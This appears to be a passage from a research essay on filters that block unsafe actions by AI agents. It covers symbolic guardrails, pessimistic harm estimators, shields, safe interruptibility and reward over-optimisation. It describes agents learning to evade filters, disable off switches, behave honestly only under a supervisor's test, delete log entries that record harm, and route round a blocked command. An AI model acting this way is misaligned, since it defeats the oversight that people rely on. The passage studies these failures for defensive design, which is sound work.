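An agent with a narrow job and a few tools is much easier to filter soundly. An airline's booking agent, for example, might only be able to look up, change and cancel tickets. A few lines of code can check that a ticket belongs to the customer before the agent cancels it, and no wording from the agent can change the result. Hong, She and colleagues call such checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). They examined the safety and security requirements for an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records.

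Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. A language model had written the medical records requirements because the original test had none. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93. The 74% is a share of written requirements, not of violations, so code would prevent a smaller share of violations if agents break the other requirements more often.

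Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with and without the checks. The agents' instructions contained the full rules in both cases.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

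With the checks on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the researchers counted only breaches of the rules that the checks enforced. Task success, a more informative measure, rose in every test, although the airline results were too noisy to rule out chance. Hong and colleagues attribute the rise to blocked agents often retrying with a safe action that completes the task, after receiving an error message that identifies the rule they broke. The delivery agent also tried another action after its first block, but with a worse outcome, perhaps because it had more unsafe alternatives than an agent with a few database tools.

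The 33 requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One told the airline agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing this with a stricter test that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this test perfectly, but an agent rewarded for customer satisfaction could ask customers to type the word. The filter would then allow compensation that the airline meant to prevent.

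Proving that a filter blocks every unsafe action is even harder for general-purpose agents, such as coding assistants, because the proof requires a precise definition of "unsafe". Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security tests for language agents, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent's behaviour as a whole.

### When the filter has to estimate harm

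If no rule captures the harm, the filter must estimate its probability, and the estimate may be too low for the action with the highest reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose judging each action by the most pessimistic theory that still fits the evidence. They compare this to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may miss a danger that only the right expert sees. The committee's highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right expert's. But one expert with a badly wrong theory could then block every action, so the filter must leave out theories that the evidence has made implausible.

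Suppose a filter rejects any action with more than a 5% risk of harm, and three theories have these invented values for one action:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 2% |
| C | 0.05 | 40% |

The weighted average risk is 3.2%, so a filter that uses the average allows the action. Bengio and colleagues' filter ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest risk estimate among the theories it kept. With α = 0.04, it keeps theory C, because C's probability of 0.05 is more than 0.04 × 1, and it rejects the action because C estimates the risk at 40%. With α = 0.1, it drops C, so the highest remaining estimate is 2% and it allows the action.

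If α is smaller than δ times the probability that the filter gave the true theory before seeing any evidence, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never drops out. While it remains, the highest risk estimate among the remaining theories is at least as high as the true risk, for every action at every step. An agent can't defeat this bound by trying more actions, because the bound covers all of them. The guarantee applies only if the true theory was among the filter's initial theories and had a probability above zero.

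### Deaths and refusals in the exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chose one of a slot machine's 10 arms and had to learn which of their features brought reward. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended, which the paper counts as a death. The arms with the highest rewards were therefore also the most dangerous. An episode also ended after 25 steps, or if the filter rejected all 10 arms. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each filter.

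The results depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the filter used few theories, rarely rejected an arm and allowed many deaths. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so deaths were rare but the agent earned little. Between these extremes, it did about as well as a filter that used the average risk, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. Pessimism therefore had no clear advantage in this experiment except at settings where the agent could do very little.

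As with shields, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Even a filter that knew the true risk of every arm allowed many deaths when its limit was 10% per step, because an agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying at some point.

At high values of α, the filter overestimated risk more often than the theory guaranteed, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, it usually underestimated the risk. This result is more worrying when an agent seeks reward, because those arms also had high rewards. The experiment didn't vary how hard the agent searched, so it doesn't show how much a stronger optimiser would gain from the underestimates.

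### Harm that happens and harm that gets recorded

A filter that learns about harm from data relies on records, which can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone or something records it. While the recording works, both theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour either. If the recording fails, the data favour the theory about records, which is the wrong one. Suppose a coding agent leaks a customer's file and deletes the log entry. The theory about actual harm predicted a report of the leak, and the theory about records predicted none. With no report, the filter shifts its belief towards the theory about records, which ignores unrecorded harm.

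A pessimistic filter partly addresses this problem. With a small enough α, it very probably keeps both theories for as long as the recording has never failed. If tampering with the record also counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm, the filter can block the first attempt to tamper. It has to block that attempt, because a successful one starts to reduce the weight the filter gives to the theory under which the next attempt would count as harmful.

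These guarantees also assume that the filter calculates the probabilities exactly. For any realistic set of theories, it would need a neural network to approximate these probabilities, and neural networks make mistakes that a search can find. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". If the agent does learn to find them, it can exploit the estimator as it could any other learned filter.

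### The risk moves to the model

A sound filter can fail only if the model it relies on is wrong. If the model is right, optimisation power does not affect safety, because the first part of Oh and colleagues' theorem holds for every policy that any algorithm produces. A perfect optimiser is then as safe behind the filter as an agent that acts at random.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured how much such errors matter. They built shields for three simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man, without knowing the true probabilities of each action's outcomes. They estimated these probabilities from 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. One kind of shield was built as if the estimates were exact. With small and moderate samples, it often failed to keep the agent as safe as the specification required, even though the agent frequently earned high rewards.

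The other kind of shield used a range for each probability and assumed the worst value within it. For example, if an action has never caused a crash in 100 tries, a 95% confidence interval includes crash probabilities of up to 3.6%. These shields met the safety requirement in every test where the researchers could build them. They reduced the agent's reward when data were scarce, and with the smallest samples the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. More data narrowed the ranges, and rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

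Sampling can correct wrong probabilities for events that the model includes, but it's less help with events that the model leaves out. Alshiekh and colleagues proved only that the agent can't break the specification before the abstraction turns out to be wrong. In their game, any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the controller, so from then on the shield may allow every action. Suppose a worn valve on the water tank lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2. The shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, which could now push the level to 102.

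The tank's controller can't make the valve wear out in a way that earns it more reward. But a coding agent can install programs, change settings and ask people to do things, and some of these actions may create situations that the filter's model doesn't cover. If the agent can earn more reward in those situations, the risk again grows with its optimisation power.

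## Which learning methods teach an agent to avoid the filter

When an agent trains behind a filter, some standard learning methods leave it proposing actions that the filter blocks, as if the filter weren't there. Others teach it to stop triggering the filter, either by proposing something else or by staying away from places where the filter is strict. The argument about fixed filters assumes the second kind of agent. Which kind training produces depends largely on whether the learning method credits the action the agent proposed or the one the filter replaced it with.

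### Safely interruptible agents

This line of research began with off switches. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside, and that earns more for fetching. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it loses the reward for that trip. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors and sort, although its owner still thinks fetching is more important.

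They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, however often people interrupt it during training, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. An agent that maximises its reward can fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can stay in one state and earn a reward of 0.9 per step, or use a second state as well and earn 1 per step. Without interruptions, staying put is worth 1.8 in total and using both states is worth 2. If people interrupt the agent in the second state at least half the time, and each interruption loses it that step's reward, using both states is worth at most 1.75. This is less than 1.8, so an agent that maximises reward never goes to the second state, where people could interrupt it.

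Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a widely used learning method, is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a closely related method, isn't, but a small change makes it so. Great ability doesn't rule out safe interruptibility. They also proved a version of it for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run this agent.

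### Adding the filter to the model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this work to any system that changes an agent's actions. One of their motives was to help prevent a problem that had already occurred with Atari games, where an agent learned to fool a learned filter. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor, plus a function P_A(a | π, s). This gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. For a filter φ, it is the total probability of all the proposals that φ turns into a:

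P_A(a | π, s) = sum of π(a′ | s) over every proposal a′ with φ(s, a′) = a.

Without a filter, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation or inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act. It can describe faulty motors too.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways for an agent to lose less reward to such changes. An agent with an *adversarial state incentive* steers towards states where the filter constrains it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. An agent with an *adversarial policy incentive* shapes its policy so that the filter doesn't trigger in the current state. It might propose a different action, or develop a network that looks harmless to a supervisor inspecting it. The delivery agent that switched from the pedestrian zone to the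 unmarked lane was responding to a policy incentive. If it had edited the map to remove the zone's marking, it would have been responding to a state incentive.

### What the update rules take into account

The simplest training objective is direct reward maximisation, which scores whole policies by the total reward they earn. An evolution strategy, for example, makes random variations of a policy, runs each one and moves towards those that scored best. The scores include the filter's effects, so the method favours any change to the policy that earns more reward by avoiding the filter, and this creates both incentives.

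Q-learning works one step at a time. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from executing action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose action a takes effect, earns reward r and leads to state s′. The method then makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the step. The filter doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. The update credits the action that took effect, so if the filter swaps a proposal for something else, the estimate for the proposal doesn't change. The maximum covers every action in the next state, including those that the filter would block. The estimates therefore settle on the same values as they would without a filter, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. Q-learning creates neither incentive.

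Sarsa replaces the maximum with the estimate for a single next action. When there is a filter, that action can be either the one the policy proposes or the one that takes effect, and Langlois and Everitt studied both versions. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the proposed action and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that takes effect, so its estimates include the filter's future interventions, but it still chooses its current action as if the filter will let it through. It therefore creates a state incentive but no policy incentive. Its policy may also never settle. If a filter intervenes only when the agent is certain to choose a particular action, that action can look best only until the agent always chooses it.

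Suppose the delivery agent can drive up to a gate where the filter stops it half the time. It gets a reward of 10 if it passes through and 0 if it doesn't, while a detour round the gate gives 8. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value the approach to the gate at 10, because their updates assume the filter won't stop the agent. An agent trained with either method chooses the gate every time and gets 5 on average. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy value the approach at 5, so an agent trained with either of them takes the detour.

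On-policy methods learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn the value of a different one. Earlier researchers suspected that this difference determines which methods learn to avoid the filter, but it can't, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the filter.

Langlois and Everitt derive each method's behaviour from its equations and also read the incentives off diagrams of cause and effect. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues later warned in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that such diagrams can mislead when one part of the environment changes in response to another. For example, a diagram may suggest that a recommender system has no incentive to change its users' opinions, because its reward comes from a model of them. But if its designers fit that model to data on how users react to recommendations, the incentive can return.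 A fixed filter avoids this particular problem because it doesn't change in response to the agent, but the problem might arise if engineers retrain the filter on the agent's behaviour.

### Four methods in three test environments

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in a small environment with imperfect oversight. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and one time in ten it gets the option it didn't choose. In either case, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 for real. Before the agent starts the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

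They adapted two other environments from earlier research. In one, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and a supervisor may permanently stop it on the way unless it first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking earns a small reward, but the environment then replaces 90% of the agent's moves with random ones, mostly away from the goal.

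| Method | Task chosen | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | real | honest | exploits | 2.7 | yes | no |

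The average rewards are for the oversight environment and follow from its rules, including the one-in-ten slip. An honest agent that chose the real task would average 1.8. In this environment, each method's 100 training runs all produced the same policy. For the other two environments, the number of runs per method is 15 in the paper's graphs but 10 in its appendix. Each method's final policies were again consistent in how they treated the off switch and the whisky.

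Only the evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well in simulation and then exploit the flaw in the real task. It needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other methods. Empirical Sarsa avoided the real task, where it expected the supervisor to stop it, and exploited the flaw in simulation, where nobody intervened.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa began with the honest policy because of the software's tie-breaking order, then learned policies that earned much less reward. They tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor stopped them every time they reached the real task. Langlois and Everitt still consider them arguably the best of the four, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

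### The cost of ignoring the filter

No method both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. In both environments something replaces the agent's actions, and a method that ignores this when the cause is an override also ignores it when the cause is damage to the agent.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by choosing which action the learning method records. If they record the move that the drunk agent proposed instead of the random one that took effect, Q-learning treats whisky as an ordinary hazard and learns to avoid it. They can still record the executed action when someone uses the off switch. But they have to decide correctly, in advance, which action to record for every way the agent's action can be changed. The approach also fails if the change depends on the agent's policy in other states, as with the supervisor's simulation.

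Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that off-policy methods can store either the agent's proposed action or the filter's replacement. If engineers store the proposal, the filter becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. If they store the replacement, Q-learning ignores the filter.

Storing the executed action doesn't guarantee that the agent ignores the filter, because the proofs assume that every action takes effect repeatedly during training. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions therefore happen only some of the time at first and become certain in the limit. If a fixed filter always blocks the pedestrian zone, the delivery agent never learns from training what that route is worth. An agent whose estimate for the route starts at 0 will come to prefer the unmarked lane at 9.5, just as a reward maximiser would. An agent that learned the route was worth 10 before engineers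 added the filter will keep proposing it, even though the filter blocks it every time.

An agent that ignores the filter can still do harm if its preferred action is an unsafe one that the filter misses. If the map had marked the lane and missed the pedestrian zone, the agent would have driven straight through the zone. But such an agent is much easier to filter, because the filter has to catch only the agent's preferred action in each state, if that action is unsafe, whereas with an agent that adapts, it has to catch every unsafe action that yields more reward than the best safe one.

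### Policy gradients and language models

Developers usually use policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning on language models, but neither of these analyses establishes how such methods behave. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether they can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one of them, REINFORCE, in a single experiment. The agent chose among three slot-machine arms worth 1, 0 and −1, but the environment favoured whichever arms the agent was least likely to choose. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst arm and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best arm and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best two arms and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

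That result reveals little about ordinary filters, because the environment altered the agent's probabilities directly and there was no single proposal to credit. Behind an ordinary filter, a policy-gradient method can sample a proposal a, observe the reward after filtering, and change the policy's parameters in proportion to

(reward − expected reward) × ∇ log π(a | s).

The last factor is the direction that increases the probability of proposal a, so proposals that earn more than expected after filtering become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. On average, these updates move the policy in the direction in which filtered reward rises fastest. The calculation treats everything after the proposal as part of an unknown environment, so it applies whether or not the filter has a gap.

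Engineers can also treat the filter as part of the policy, but this may make no difference. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proved that both approaches make identical updates at every step if the policy chooses actions at random and training uses a common method of estimating expected reward. The proof covers basic policy-gradient methods but not PPO, a popular refinement. *FAITH* (2026) used PPO to train a policy behind a learned filter, with no safety term in the policy's reward. The paper states that training through the filter lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions.

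However, agents may adapt slowly. Markgraf and colleagues studied filters that replace each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. Many proposals then lead to the same action and reward, so the agent can't tell which is closer to being allowed. In a simplified drone example, a deterministic policy never reached the safe actions in 50 updates. When a filter blocks everything an agent proposes, the agent can learn about a gap in the filter only by happening to sample an action inside it.

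None of these papers trained a language model, so applying their findings to one is an inference. When a language model trains behind a filter, the updates change the probability of the text the model wrote, including any command the filter blocked, while the reward depends on what happened after filtering. The training therefore credits proposals, so it should resemble direct reward maximisation and create both incentives, at least when the filter judges each proposal separately.

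The inference is weaker for a supervisor who tests the model outside its training episodes. In the oversight environment, the policy-gradient formula would not credit what the policy did during the supervisor's test run. The policy would still learn to exploit the flaw in simulation, where that earns a reward of 1, and to avoid the real task, much as Empirical Sarsa did. It would have to learn to behave well for the test in some other way, such as by reasoning about the test or carrying over habits from similar situations.

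### The objection that reward is not the agent's goal

Even if training favours policies that get past the filter, the trained agent may not be pursuing reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens certain behaviour in certain situations and need not become the agent's goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is making decisions about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those decisions. If the robot later works out how the button operates, it has no particular reason to press it.

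Turner adds that the theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximising policy require the agent to try every action, which no sensible real-world agent would do. An AI that tried each action even once would soon destroy itself. His other example is evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they left but didn't make that their goal.

The writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A commenter on Turner's essay replied that developers typically use gradient descent to find policies that achieve a lot of reward. Turner accepts that training selects for high reward, but answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward, such as putting rubbish in bins.

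However, if blocked actions earn no reward, training strengthens only behaviour that the filter allows, whatever the agent's goal. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. The delivery agent doesn't have to be a reward optimizer to drive down the lane, because doing so delivers the parcel. Ofria's digital organisms got past their test without having any goals.

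Turner's objection does weaken the argument in other ways. An agent that never tries the lane can't earn a reward for using it, so premise 4 may fail. The agent's habits may also stay safe in new situations. If every highly rewarded route in training happened to be a quiet street without pedestrians, the agent may have learned to prefer quiet streets and may keep to them even when an unmarked lane would be faster.

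### Filters that the agent first meets at deployment

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, because it would operate as before if someone converted the heater into a cooler. Its designers, however, would have built it differently if they had known about the change. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Adding a new filter doesn't change how a frozen policy responds to each situation. The filter may fail to block some of the policy's unsafe proposals, but only by chance.

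If engineers remove a filter after training, an agent that ignored it during training has an advantage. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car on the road during training but not afterwards. A car that has learned to rely on these corrections would be dangerous without them.

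An agent that can plan, such as a coding agent looking for a way round a denial, adapts to the filter without further training. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after training such an agent only optimises its actions, whereas people also keep learning new goals.

Turner's objection matters most for this kind of agent, because it often has no reward to maximise at deployment. It ranks its options by what training taught it to pursue. If it learned only to finish tasks, it will rank them much as the primary reward would, and it will treat a block as an obstacle to get round. If it also learned to respect the reason for a block, premise 1 is false for that agent, even though the filter never changes.

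## Why more search finds more of a filter's mistakes

Behind a fixed filter, an agent that tries enough actions will probably find a gap, even a very small one. Suppose each action it tries has a probability q of being unsafe, getting past the filter and paying more than any safe action could. If the agent tries n actions independently, the chance that none of them has this combination is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

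1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Actions tried | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Halving q, the chance that a single try finds one of the filter's mistakes, only doubles the number of tries the agent needs. The agent has a 63% chance of finding a mistake within 1,000 tries if q = 0.001, and within 2,000 tries if q = 0.0005. If the agent's computing budget doubles every year, engineers who halve q gain one year.

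Real attempts are rarely independent. A language model that answers the same question 1,000 times gives many near-copies, and repeating a safe answer doesn't widen the search. Tasks also differ in q. Suppose q averages 0.001 because 1% of tasks have a q of 0.1 and the rest have a q of zero. Trying 10,000 actions on one random task then finds an exploit only 1% of the time, compared with 99.995% if every task had a q of 0.001. On the vulnerable tasks, however, even ten tries find an exploit 65% of the time.

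Learning has the opposite effect. The formula describes an agent that doesn't learn from earlier attempts, but training makes actions similar to past successes more likely. A single rewarded exploit can raise q for every later attempt, so a learning agent may need far fewer attempts than the table shows.

### Average accuracy and selected actions

The formula also assumes that no safe action can earn as much reward as the unsafe one. On many tasks, more search finds better safe actions as well as better unsafe ones, and which kind gets chosen depends on which more often has extremely high rewards.

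Suppose 99% of the actions that a filter allows are safe, and their rewards follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are unsafe. Their rewards also have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 2, because cutting corners sometimes earns a very high reward and sometimes ruins the task. Each unsafe action causes a loss of 10, which the reward leaves out. The table shows what happens as the agent becomes more selective.

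| Agent accepts | Share of allowed actions that qualify | Unsafe share of those | Average reward after filtering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any allowed action | all | 1% | 0 | −0.1 |
| rewards above 2 | 1 in 41 | 6.6% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| rewards above 3 | 1 in 500 | 33% | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| rewards above 4 | 1 in 3,900 | 88% | 4.7 | −4.1 |

A tester who sampled the allowed actions at random would find 99% of them safe, but an agent that accepts only rewards above 4 would choose an unsafe action most of the time. Some selection improves the true reward, but more selection lowers it below its level with no selection.

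This result depends on the unsafe rewards having a wider spread than the safe ones. If safe and unsafe rewards had the same spread, the unsafe share would stay at 1% however selective the agent was. If the unsafe rewards had the narrower spread, the share would fall as the agent became more selective. So to judge whether more search is dangerous, testers need to know how often the filter makes mistakes among the actions with the highest rewards, as well as its average accuracy.

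Learned filters may be least accurate on those actions. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes a similar problem with reward models, which are neural networks that learn to score answers from human judgements. A reward model can have a low average error on its training data while the policy that maximises its score behaves very badly. For example, a chatbot can give harmful answers in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. If harmful answers in that style make up one in ten million training examples, misjudging all of them adds almost nothing to the average error, but a policy that maximises the score may use that style every time.

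Lukas and co-authors proved that training data covering every possible action are enough if the average error is sufficiently small. However, the error has to be smaller when the rarest actions are rarer, which soon makes the requirement impractical. Their worst-case analysis shows that a reward model with low error can have a disastrous best policy, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

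The same reasoning applies to a classifier that passes or blocks answers, except that the classifier's mistakes don't by themselves give the policy a reason to exploit them. A reward model that overrates the emoji style does, because the policy earns more reward by using it. If a filter misses the style, it only fails to block harmful answers written that way, so the policy will use the style only if the primary reward favours harmful answers for some other reason.

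### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it, and two of them matter most here.

*Regressional Goodhart* means selecting for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height goes along with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will usually be less able than their height suggests. If a measure equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point on the measure brings on average

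Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

extra points of quality. With equal variances, half of each point is real. More selection is then less useful than it looks, but it never lowers the expected quality.

In *extremal Goodhart*, selection goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were related, so a higher score can come with a worse result. Suppose longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, so the model learned to prefer length. A policy that maximises the model's score will eventually write answers so long that extra length no longer helps. OpenAI researchers saw policies write long answers even when short ones would have been better. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because typical outputs don't show them.

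Filters can fail in both ways. A noisy classifier will sometimes score an unsafe action just below its cutoff, and an agent that keeps trying variants selects for those errors. The rule against "curl" commands fails in the extremal way, because it catches many ordinary attempts to fetch a web address but misses the Python script an agent may write instead.

### Measuring how far an agent has moved

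Counting candidates works for an agent that samples and selects, but training changes the policy itself. Researchers therefore often measure optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = sum over actions a of π(a) × log[π(a)/π₀(a)].

It is zero if the two policies are identical. If the starting policy chose an action one time in 1,000 and the new policy always chooses it, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.)

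For *best-of-n* sampling, in which the agent draws n candidates from its starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive this by giving each candidate a percentile u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting policy's outputs that it beats. A single draw is equally likely to have any percentile, so its percentile has density 1. The percentile of the best of n draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the best of n draws, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average of log u is −1/n.

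This gives 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000. In the first example, where q = 0.001, going from 1.4 to 8.2 nats raised the agent's chance of finding an exploit from 1% to near certainty.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to score its answers.

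As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

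*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* links α to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also improved the gold scores. A larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner, although the paper compared only two sizes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so the same limit in nats can't serve as a safety limit for both. The paper also warns that the curves may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

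*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

More recent work asks how much extra data a longer search needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the gain in average true reward is at most

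σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of human comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates worth trying grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Doubling the useful search takes at least about twice the data.

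A test of the prediction used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per question. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent, so a comparison of two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise between answers, which is partly why developers use them.

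These curves don't apply directly to a filter that only passes or blocks. A policy trained on a reward model scores higher whenever it finds an answer that the model overrates more, so training keeps pushing it towards the model's errors. A filter gives no extra reward for passing by a wide margin, so the agent moves into the filter's gap only if the primary reward draws it there. This happened in the bell-curve example, where the true reward also rose and then fell. A filter can therefore produce a curve of the same shape, but where it peaks can't be predicted from α and β measured on reward models.

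### What the objective leaves out

Even a reward that is perfectly accurate about what it covers can cause harm by leaving something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people value and that compete for limited resources. A robot maximises a fixed objective that covers only some of them. It keeps taking resources from the omitted attributes as long as the attributes in its objective would gain from them.

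Their example is a system that recommends posts. The value of a state to people is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system maximises only the first two. As it shifts resources, it may reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the first two are about 7.1 each and the total is only 14.1.

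Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any such incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level, as long as a neglected attribute can fall low enough. They assumed that the robot gets as close as possible to the maximum of its objective. They also assumed that moving too far in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, so the robot can't keep increasing one attribute without unacceptably reducing another.

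An agent with a primary reward fits this model because safety is one of the attributes its objective leaves out. A filter can help by setting a minimum for an attribute. If a filter keeps community well-being at 5 or above, maximising the first two attributes ends with a total of 17.2 instead of 14.1. Diversity still falls to zero because the filter doesn't measure it. Adding a minimum of 5 for diversity would bring the total back to 20. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a filter to fail at what it measures accurately, but the agent may sacrifice whatever neither the reward nor the filter covers.

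A newer theorem tries to calculate how much information a safe objective would need. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold, which lies between the value of acting without any knowledge and the much lower value of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above the threshold, the score must contain at least

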